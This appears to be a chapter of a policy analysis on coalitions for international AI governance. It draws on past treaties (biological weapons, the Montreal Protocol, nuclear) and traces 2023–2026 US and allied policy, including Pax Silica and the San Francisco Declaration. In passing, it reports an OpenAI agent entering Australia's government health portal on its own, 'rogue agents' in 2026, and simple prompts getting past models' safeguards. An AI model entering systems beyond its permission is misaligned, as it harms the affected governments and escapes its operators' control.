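In November 1969, before the United States asked other countries to give up biological weapons, President Richard Nixon ended the American programme and ordered its stocks destroyed. The weapons were unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons had little need for them. But weaker enemies could afford them, so the United States had good reason to want a worldwide ban.

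Britain had already proposed a treaty. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union as its official sponsors. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Almost every state has joined.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. An early British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators dropped that provision.

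The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme almost as soon as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible for years.

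The best evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, a director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. British officials shared what he told them with Washington, and the two governments confronted Moscow together. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but its military laboratories stayed closed and the visits stopped within a few years. These close allies did some of the investigating that had not been done under the treaty, but too late to prevent the programme.

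Kanatjan Alibekov, who was second in command at Biopreparat and later moved to the United States, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Soviet leaders may have encouraged this belief to justify their own programme. The belief could still have persuaded honest scientists to take part, and there was no inspection system that might have corrected it.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheating while exposing the secrets of drug companies and American biodefence laboratories. European allies wanted to continue but did not conclude the protocol without the United States. Many of the same governments had agreed to ban landmines without American participation four years earlier.

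Biological weapons may be a better guide than nuclear weapons to how hard it is to inspect AI. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, just as a data centre can run a customer service program or train a dangerous model. The Biological Weapons Convention deals with this by banning germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. An inspector therefore has to judge the purpose of the work as well as what is in the tank. A compute limit is easier to check because an inspector can count chips without working out what a developer intends, but it covers harmless models and misses small dangerous ones.

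### The Montreal Protocol

Companies once widely used chemicals called *chlorofluorocarbons* (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Elizabeth DeSombre notes that international negotiations began while governments were still unsure how bad the damage was and how much it would cost to prevent.

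In May 1985, British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica were far lower than anyone had predicted. DuPont, an American company and the world's largest producer of CFCs, took the lead in developing substitutes, according to the newsletter Capital Chemist. American producers came to support international limits in 1986, partly because they expected regulation at home and did not want European competitors to escape it. This is a promising precedent for AI because, if the United States regulated its own developers, they would have a commercial reason to want the same rules abroad.

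American diplomats, led by Richard Benedick, initially sought to cut CFCs by up to 95%. Some of their firmest opponents were allies, including Britain and France, which had large CFC producers. The European Community at first offered little more than a limit on further growth. Canada and Norway supported the United States, as did neutral Sweden and Finland. West Germany helped shift the European position, and members of the US Congress threatened to restrict imports from countries that did not act. In September 1987, 24 countries agreed to cut their use of the main CFCs by half by the end of the 1990s. The Soviet Union signed after winning permission to finish factories in its existing five-year plan.

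Allies therefore followed the United States when the science, their own industries or the prospect of trade restrictions gave them reason to. The alliance does not explain which countries agreed and which resisted.

The economist Scott Barrett examined the ozone treaty's design in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009). A technical panel that includes people from the affected industries tells governments which substitutes are ready. Governments can then phase out the old chemical, which gives companies a reason to look for the next substitute. An AI agreement could similarly make a safety method compulsory once independent testers had shown that it worked.

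The protocol also limits each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. Importers therefore have obligations too, and a country cannot meet its target simply by moving its factories abroad.

Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but some of the largest still hesitated. In 1990 rich countries agreed to set up a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. By 2009 the fund had received more than $2.5 billion. The protocol also banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Negotiators had planned to extend the ban to products made using CFCs but not containing them, but experts decided this was impractical because a circuit board cleaned with a CFC, for example, looks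 like any other. Import bans on goods made with uncertified AI would meet the same problem.

Forty-six countries, including the main producers, ratified the Montreal Protocol early on, and ratification became universal in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Developed countries stopped producing nearly all CFCs by 1996, and the rest of the world did so by 2010. In 2016 the parties agreed to reduce HFCs as well, which are substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, treats this as evidence that the treaty can act quickly on a new problem.

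Some countries still broke the rules. Russia missed its deadline in the 1990s and complied only after receiving money and facing the threat of trade restrictions. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Training an AI model leaves no trace comparable to CFCs, which can be detected in the air far from the factory that made them.

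### How a trade ban can tip

Members never used the ozone treaty's ban on trade with outsiders against a country for staying out. Barrett thinks the threat was enough, because it was believable. Members did not want CFC production to move to countries outside the treaty, so enforcing the ban would have helped them.

Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out a version of Barrett's model. As an invented example, suppose ten equal states all trade with one another. Joining the treaty costs a state 5, and the resulting cut in its CFCs is worth 3 to every state, including itself. If all ten join, each receives 30 and pays 5, for a gain of 25. But each state gets back only 3 of the 5 it pays for its own cut, so it would rather leave the cuts to the others.

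Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and trade with each partner is worth 1. Let *m* be the number of other states that have joined. A state loses its trade with the 9 − *m* states outside if it joins, and with the *m* members if it stays out.

Joining is worth: 3(*m* + 1) − 5 − (9 − *m*)

Staying out is worth: 3*m* − *m*

Joining minus staying out: 2*m* − 11

| Other states already in | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Better choice |
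|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | Stay out |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | Stay out |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | Join |
| 9 | 25 | 18 | Join |

Joining benefits a country once six others have joined, so the tipping point is seven members. Below that number each member would do better to leave, and above it each outsider would do better to join. The trade ban has turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but some countries still have to join before it benefits them to do so.

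A treaty can protect states that ratify early by taking effect only when enough others have ratified it too. If the threshold is seven, the first six lose nothing while they wait. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the substances it controlled. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites research by Wagner showing that early adoption by some countries caused others to follow, as the model predicts.

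Paying part of a poor state's cost of joining also helps. If joining cost the state 5 units and a fund paid 4 of them, the state would gain by joining once four others had joined.

Barrett and Dannenberg also tested trade penalties in a laboratory, where players voted on whether to link trade to a shared goal. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Players used the second method less often, but it succeeded more often and left groups better off. A US-led AI coalition should therefore probably get its main partners to agree before it threatens anyone, though players in a laboratory face much smaller stakes than governments.

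States are very unequal in AI. Suppose two of the ten refuse to join, and trade with each of them is worth 5 instead of 1. If seven of the other eight have joined, the eighth would incur a net cost of 2 by joining and lose 10 in trade with the two large states, while saving only 7 in trade with members. It would therefore stay out, and the seven would have even less reason to remain. But if one of the two large states joined, the eighth would save 12 in trade and lose 5, so it would join too. This is a good argument for American participation, though the model does not explain why the United States would want to take part.

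The ozone treaty's ban on buying CFCs from non-members was believable because members were giving up CFCs anyway and so lost little by it. It would also be harder to make a ban on American AI models believable, because refusing them would be expensive.

### How well the comparisons fit AI

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible materials** | Radioactive material, large plants | Ordinary laboratory equipment | Factories, gases in the air | Large data centres, but not small clusters or copied weights |
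| **Actors at the start** | A handful of states | Many states could build them | A few dozen producers | Companies in two countries, and anyone with copied weights |
| **Private developers** | Few | Few weapon makers, many civilian laboratories | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| **Agreement on the danger** | Strong after Hiroshima | Strong | Strong by the late 1980s | Disputed |
| **Substitutes** | An ally's protection, for some states | Nuclear weapons, for the great powers | Other chemicals | None as versatile |
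| **Speed** | 22 years from the Baruch Plan to the NPT | 6 years from Britain's first draft to a treaty in force | 13 years from first warning to treaty | New models within months |

Much of the published criticism concerns the nuclear comparison. Zaidi and Dafoe think the history is useful, but they accept the familiar objections about private developers and AI's many economic uses. They list several others, including that governments kept much of early nuclear technology secret, whereas a lot of AI research is public. AI's dangers are also harder to demonstrate than those of nuclear weapons, which everyone could see after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

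Zaidi and Dafoe also see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being useful, which may be the most serious difference from nuclear weapons for a US-China agreement. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security, so it can accept a limit. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like.

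Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also point out that software is harder for inspectors to track than uranium. Controlling chips partly solves this problem, but Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who support such controls, accept two limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and someone who obtains a trained model's weights no longer needs the chips that trained it. Baker is more hopeful, and thinks verification could become no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early. Even that standard would leave room for serious cheating, since the IAEA failed to find Iraq's secret nuclear programme despite having physical material to track.

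Even sharing safety technology requires some trust. Ding, whose work Hatz also reviews, studied American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Rivals could share simple ideas fairly easily, but complex systems required their engineers to work together, which risked exposing secrets. Advice on isolating a test computer from the internet might therefore be easy to share with China, but sharing a method for controlling a model's behaviour might reveal how the model works.

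*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* raises a broader objection, as it finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The cases in this section fit that pattern. Neither superpower gave up the atomic bomb in 1946, and the NPT mostly restricted other countries. The United States had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, and the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons anyway.

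The Montreal Protocol was negotiated under easier conditions. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists a danger that was simple to explain, strong scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. The companies that made CFCs were also well placed to sell the replacements. An AI developer that stops training larger models has no equally profitable product to sell instead. Rules on containment, testing and reporting accidents are closer to the CFC case, because a company can follow them and still sell its models.

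AI changes much faster than any of these technologies did, and diplomacy was slow even for nuclear weapons. The world's stock of them grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, nine years before the NPT opened for signature. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this delay. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. An AI treaty could update its compute limits in the same way, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them.

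## US policy on AI and its allies since 2023

An AI treaty like the Montreal Protocol would need a powerful sponsor, a role the United States played in the ozone negotiations. US policy on AI has moved away from that role since 2023. Joe Biden's administration asked allies to help it test models, while Donald Trump's second administration asks them to buy American AI, help protect its supply chain and reject global regulation.

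### Shared testing under Biden

In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The State Department's *US International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* (2024) promised to work on technology with any country that wanted it to be "open, safe, and secure".

Britain was the United States' closest partner. In April 2024 the two governments agreed that their new AI safety institutes would test models together and exchange staff. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the British institute, which then had just over 30 staff in London, planned a second office near OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute had just tested five publicly available models and found that simple prompts could get past the safeguards of all five. Michelle Donelan, the British technology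 secretary, said the alliance with the United States was central to her plan for international safety standards. By the end of 2024 the two institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

Britain gave up very little in this cooperation and gained access to models it could not build. The United States gained a second team of skilled testers, and the companies took part voluntarily. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence that Washington could have persuaded allies to accept an expensive safety rule.

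The United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. Less than two years later, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The two decisions are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 resolution created no new body. But most governments supported UN work on AI both times, and the main change was in the US position.

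### Refusals in Paris, New Delhi and New York

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned European governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies.

The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Vance objected to too much regulation, while the British government said that the statement was unclear about global governance in practice and did not deal adequately with national security.

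At the UN in September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected international control of AI. In February 2026, he told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The United States still endorsed the summit's voluntary closing declaration. It will therefore sign some international statements about AI, provided they give no outside body any authority.

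In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards for AI during a trip to the UN General Assembly. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

In August 2025 Trump also threatened to impose extra tariffs, and restrict exports of American chips, on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory against American companies. The threat was not specifically about AI safety, but an ally that required tests of frontier models would be regulating mostly American companies and could reasonably fear the same treatment.

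It is hard to tell whether such threats have worked. GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the parts of its AI Act that cover "high-risk" uses. Large European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was at most one cause.

### The AI export programme

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI. Groups of companies can offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can support approved packages with loans and guarantees. A country that buys the whole package is less likely to choose a Chinese supplier later.

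At the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, described the strategy as three races, for innovation, market share and secure supply chains. The aim in the race for market share is to make American-led systems "the global default".

US policy on AI does not always put formal allies first. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each to two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Neither country has a defence treaty with the United States. The department required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions. It could also require safety tests or prompt notice of accidents as conditions of sale, but these have not been the purpose of the programme.

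### Pax Silica

Helberg also runs *Pax Silica*, the US-led grouping on AI supply chains. The United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA. The State Department said the aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that can use their position to pressure other countries. It denied wanting to isolate any one country, but the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the initiative as a coalition to compete with China.

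The Pax Silica declaration is about prosperity and secure supply. The December text, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, begins with a shared commitment to economic security and then recalls Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy. The *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website begins with the same commitment but omits the reference to Trump and moves on to supply chains. The omission may have made the text easier for European governments to sign.

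The grouping grew quickly. After a second summit in Washington in June 2026, it had 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. At that summit, 35 economies also signed a statement on AI opportunity. Bean notes criticism that the initiative is non-binding and unfocused, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Leaving out Canada is odd for a grouping of trusted partners, since Canada is a NATO ally and belongs to the network of AI security institutes.

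European governments joined Pax Silica with reservations. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* points out that the EU decided to join two weeks after presenting a plan to depend less on foreign technology. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that France had called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe" and that the European Commission confirmed that the declaration was not legally binding.

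The Netherlands joined the US chip pact on 23 June, the same week it was lobbying Washington against a bill to restrict ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). Membership gave the Dutch a place in the discussions without requiring them to give up any sales.

### What the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to

On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The nine were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text.

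The declaration sets out a "common understanding" that sensitive technology and the infrastructure behind AI supply chains need protection. The technology includes chips, software, materials and knowledge whose theft, transfer or misuse could endanger the signatories. The infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups.

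The declaration is not legally binding, so a government could sign it and leave its laws unchanged. It sets no deadline, names no authority to judge whether a country has done enough, and includes no penalty. It also provides no money and does not divide production among the signatories, according to Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*.

The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption in important industries, supply chain cooperation, "safe harbors" and supply chain security hubs, and "SI security and resilience". (SI stands for super intelligence, the US government's name for AI.) The last group sounds closest to AI safety, but neither the declaration nor the State Department's announcement describes its task.

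The security group could protect chips and model weights from theft, defend networks from attacks by AI, or test whether models behave safely. Protecting chips and weights is the most likely, because much of the declaration concerns theft and hostile control. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* also says that the groups will work on protecting technology and infrastructure. If the signatories want the security group to deal with accidents inside AI companies, they will have to add that to its work.

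The declaration would not have helped Australia in June, because a health statistics portal is not part of an AI supply chain and OpenAI's agent was not a hostile government or a smuggler. The word "misuse" might cover a person who used a model to attack the portal, but it does not clearly cover a company whose model did so by itself. Signing the declaration did not give Australia a right to be told about similar incidents in the future.

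Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the following week, as Anews reported. By early December, there seem to have been no reports that any of them had signed. They may have needed more time, but EU governments had objected before the ceremony to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to Europe's freedom to make its own rules, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

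Vague definitions matter because the working groups will later decide what the declaration means in practice. A European government that has accepted a broad definition of sensitive technology may find it harder to refuse a US request for a particular export control. Key4biz makes a similar argument, though it also expects Europe to benefit from sharing information about weak points in supply chains.

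### The dispute over British access

While Pax Silica was growing, Washington restricted the early access to new models that Britain particularly wanted for its AI Security Institute. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American partners without first giving it to the institute. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the British out of its pre-release testing.

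The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost all access.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

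A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were safe before partners received the models. This reason makes some sense for models that can find software flaws, because each new user gives thieves another chance to steal them. But Britain already shares some of its most secret intelligence with the United States. The official also said that the companies were American and that Washington had applied this policy to "every new frontier model".

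That claim is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless the Americans had finished their own review first. Public reports describe a request, not a legal order. However, the administration had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, so the company had reason to take a request seriously.

The dispute ended on 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* credits his lobbying for the American reversal. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives were able to talk.

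No report mentions a British concession in return, but the institute lost its chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before release. Narayan's announcement came 41 days after the launch. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list every model under test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

Britain also has less reason to rely on the arrangement. When asked whether it would last, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He argued that Britain should develop more of its own technology.

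Washington did not publicly ask Britain to change any policy, so Britain could do nothing in particular to keep its access. Britain had worked closely with American institutes and companies for three years and still lost access to an important model. The episode therefore lowered *p*, the probability in the earlier compliance inequality that an ally who complies receives what the leader offers. The reversal probably undid part of that drop, but British ministers now know that the White House can interrupt access without warning.

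### Who signed both documents

In September 2026, a group of leaders called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission in the group. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed the call and signed the San Francisco Declaration eight weeks later. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists other backers of the call as members of the wider Pax Silica grouping.

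| | Security tie to the United States | Leaders' call | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Treaty ally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | Partner without a defence treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Partner without a defence treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland and Norway | NATO allies | Yes | Yes | Not among the first ten |
| European Commission | Most EU countries are in NATO | Yes | Yes, through the EU | Expected in November, unconfirmed |

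These governments apparently see no contradiction in working with Washington to protect the AI supply chain while asking for controls that Washington opposes. Australia is the clearest example. It backed the leaders' call three days before making the OpenAI breach public, then signed the American declaration while preparing a law to regulate companies like OpenAI.

Only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, of the nine partners that signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, have a defence treaty with it, so such treaties do not explain who signed. India avoids formal alliances, and Qatar has a presidential promise of protection but no treaty. Several signatories do have something useful for AI, such as chip factories, engineers, or money and energy for data centres.

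Signing both documents was easy because neither is binding. Countries would face a harder choice if the United States threatened to withhold chips from any that made testing compulsory. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates might then give up compulsory testing, since both want to host large data centres that use American chips.

### Whether friction has reduced American influence

Trump has given allies several reasons to be wary. In 2025 he imposed tariffs on nearly all of them, and the European Union, Japan and South Korea accepted rates of 15% on most of their goods. In January 2026 he threatened further tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. He dropped the threat within days.

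Australian public opinion of the United States had already worsened. In the Lowy Institute's 2025 poll, 36% of Australians trusted the United States to act responsibly in the world, down from 56% a year earlier. But 80% still thought the alliance was important for Australia's security.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 37% of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. These figures suggest that an American safety proposal would start with less public trust than a European one, though opinion may have changed since the Greenland threat and the rogue agents of 2026.

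Governments have not simply followed public opinion. Six of the eight countries that Trump threatened over Greenland (Britain, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) were in Pax Silica by the end of June. The other two, Denmark and France, were not on The National's list. If resentment alone decided membership, fewer of the eight would probably have joined. But joining required little of them, and a country worried about losing access to American chips might join because it no longer trusts Washington.

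The Dutch rejection of the MATCH Act, the bill aimed at ASML, is not clear evidence of lost trust, because a friendlier American president might have faced the same refusal. European governments resisted a similar demand over the Siberian pipeline in 1982, when they had much more confidence in the alliance.

Friction probably matters more over the long run, because it encourages allies to look for substitutes. On 2 December 2026 the leaders of Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands signed a different document in Paris, a declaration on strengthening Europe's position as a leading force in technology (Regeringskansliet, *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft inom teknik*, 2026). The leaders of France, Finland and Croatia also signed it, as did eight European companies. ASML and the French AI developer Mistral announced that they would build computing infrastructure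 in Europe for training and running advanced models.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the meeting that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. A further 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion in total, much less than a single large American technology company spends on data centres in a year. Europe will depend on American AI for some time, but it is trying to reduce how much of its technology Washington can cut off.

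The new name for AI has caused a smaller dispute. The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* reports that Trump signed an executive order to call it "super intelligence". Researchers normally use that term for the far more capable AI that the draft treaty discussed earlier would prevent, so a government that wants limits on such systems could look foolish signing a declaration in favour of "SI-led growth". The ten signatories resolved this with a footnote stating that for some participants the term refers to "artificial intelligence". The compromise was easy, but Washington lost some goodwill over a word that did nothing for its aims.

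### Two arguments about American leadership

The administration's case begins with the race against China. According to Decode39, Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that the American lead in AI is not permanent and that the US must coordinate with allies to keep it. If safety rules slowed American developers but not Chinese ones, Washington could lose the lead that gives it influence over how other countries use AI.

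Helberg made a related argument about supply chains when he told Congress that the important question was "who will control the industrial foundations that make AI possible", New India Abroad reported. A country that depends on China for minerals or hardware may not be free to enforce safety rules that Beijing dislikes, so supporters can argue that secure supply must come first. They also object that a global regulator would give foreign governments power over American companies, and that American voters could not remove the people in charge.

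These are serious arguments against handing control to a UN agency, but they are weaker against a duty to warn another government after an accident. OpenAI could have told Australia about the breach sooner without slowing the training of its next model or giving China any advantage. The sovereignty argument also applies to Australia, whose voters had no say over the company that entered their government's server. A government that defends its own right to make rules is inconsistent if it threatens other countries with tariffs for exercising the same right.

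Some of the strongest calls for a different policy have come from American companies. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

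The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) presents the plan as a slowdown, but evaluators inside a company do not slow development unless someone can act on their findings. Large developers also have a commercial interest in regulation, since they can afford to comply with rules that might ruin a smaller competitor. Like the American makers of CFCs, they would want foreign rivals to face the same costs.

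If the United States led on AI safety, it could offer allies things no one else can, including early access to models and a say in how American companies test them. The administration has refused to lead, which gives others a chance to do so. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global AI regulation, NDTV Profit reported. Britain can bring governments together, but it needs American permission to test the models they would discuss.

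The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration could make it more useful without a new treaty or any limit on training. They could ask the "SI security and resilience" group to design a system for warning one another when an AI agent enters a government's computers. The US government does not object to such a system in principle. VOA reported that American and Chinese officials had talked in September about an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, though it was not yet working when the ten countries signed the declaration.

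## Coalitions of states that do not wait for Washington

The San Francisco signatories could build a warning system for AI accidents only if the United States agreed. Other governments have looked for ways to act without US approval. In September 2026 a group of them called for an international AI institution, and some analysts want middle powers to go further and bar untested models from their markets.

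### The September call

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It calls on companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region can get expert help. Finally, it asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

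Støre compared this institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the IAEA has a treaty and inspectors. The call is not binding and names no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not explicitly ask for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A government could endorse it without deciding what to do about a company that refused a test.

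The first 22 endorsers came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with Finland's president and prime minister both signing. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The call stayed open to others, so the later count of 21 countries may include a new endorser, or it may count Finland twice.

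The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the first list. The group therefore lacked both countries that build frontier AI, as well as Britain's testing institute.

Twelve of the 20 countries have a defence treaty with the United States, so American opposition to global AI governance did not stop these allies from endorsing the call. But the endorsement required very little of them, and a few of the same governments later signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration.

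### What followed in Paris and at the UN

Some of the missing governments took part in a meeting on AI safety that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris on 9 November. The leaders of Britain and Japan attended in person or by video, as did the US treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call as part of its groundwork.

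The Paris text is more detailed. Governments, developers and researchers promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of test results that are safe to publish, and better early warning of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers agreed to let qualified outside experts evaluate their systems and to build ways of shutting those systems down. Governments agreed to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

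Australia lacked several of these things when OpenAI's agent entered its health portal. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French government announced no timetable or penalties, so the companies' promises have the same weakness as those made in Seoul in 2024. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Britain plans to raise the subject at the G20, a group of large economies, when it holds the presidency in 2027.

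UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call the day it appeared and repeated its proposal for an institution, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned the meeting that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier.

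On 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press for it.

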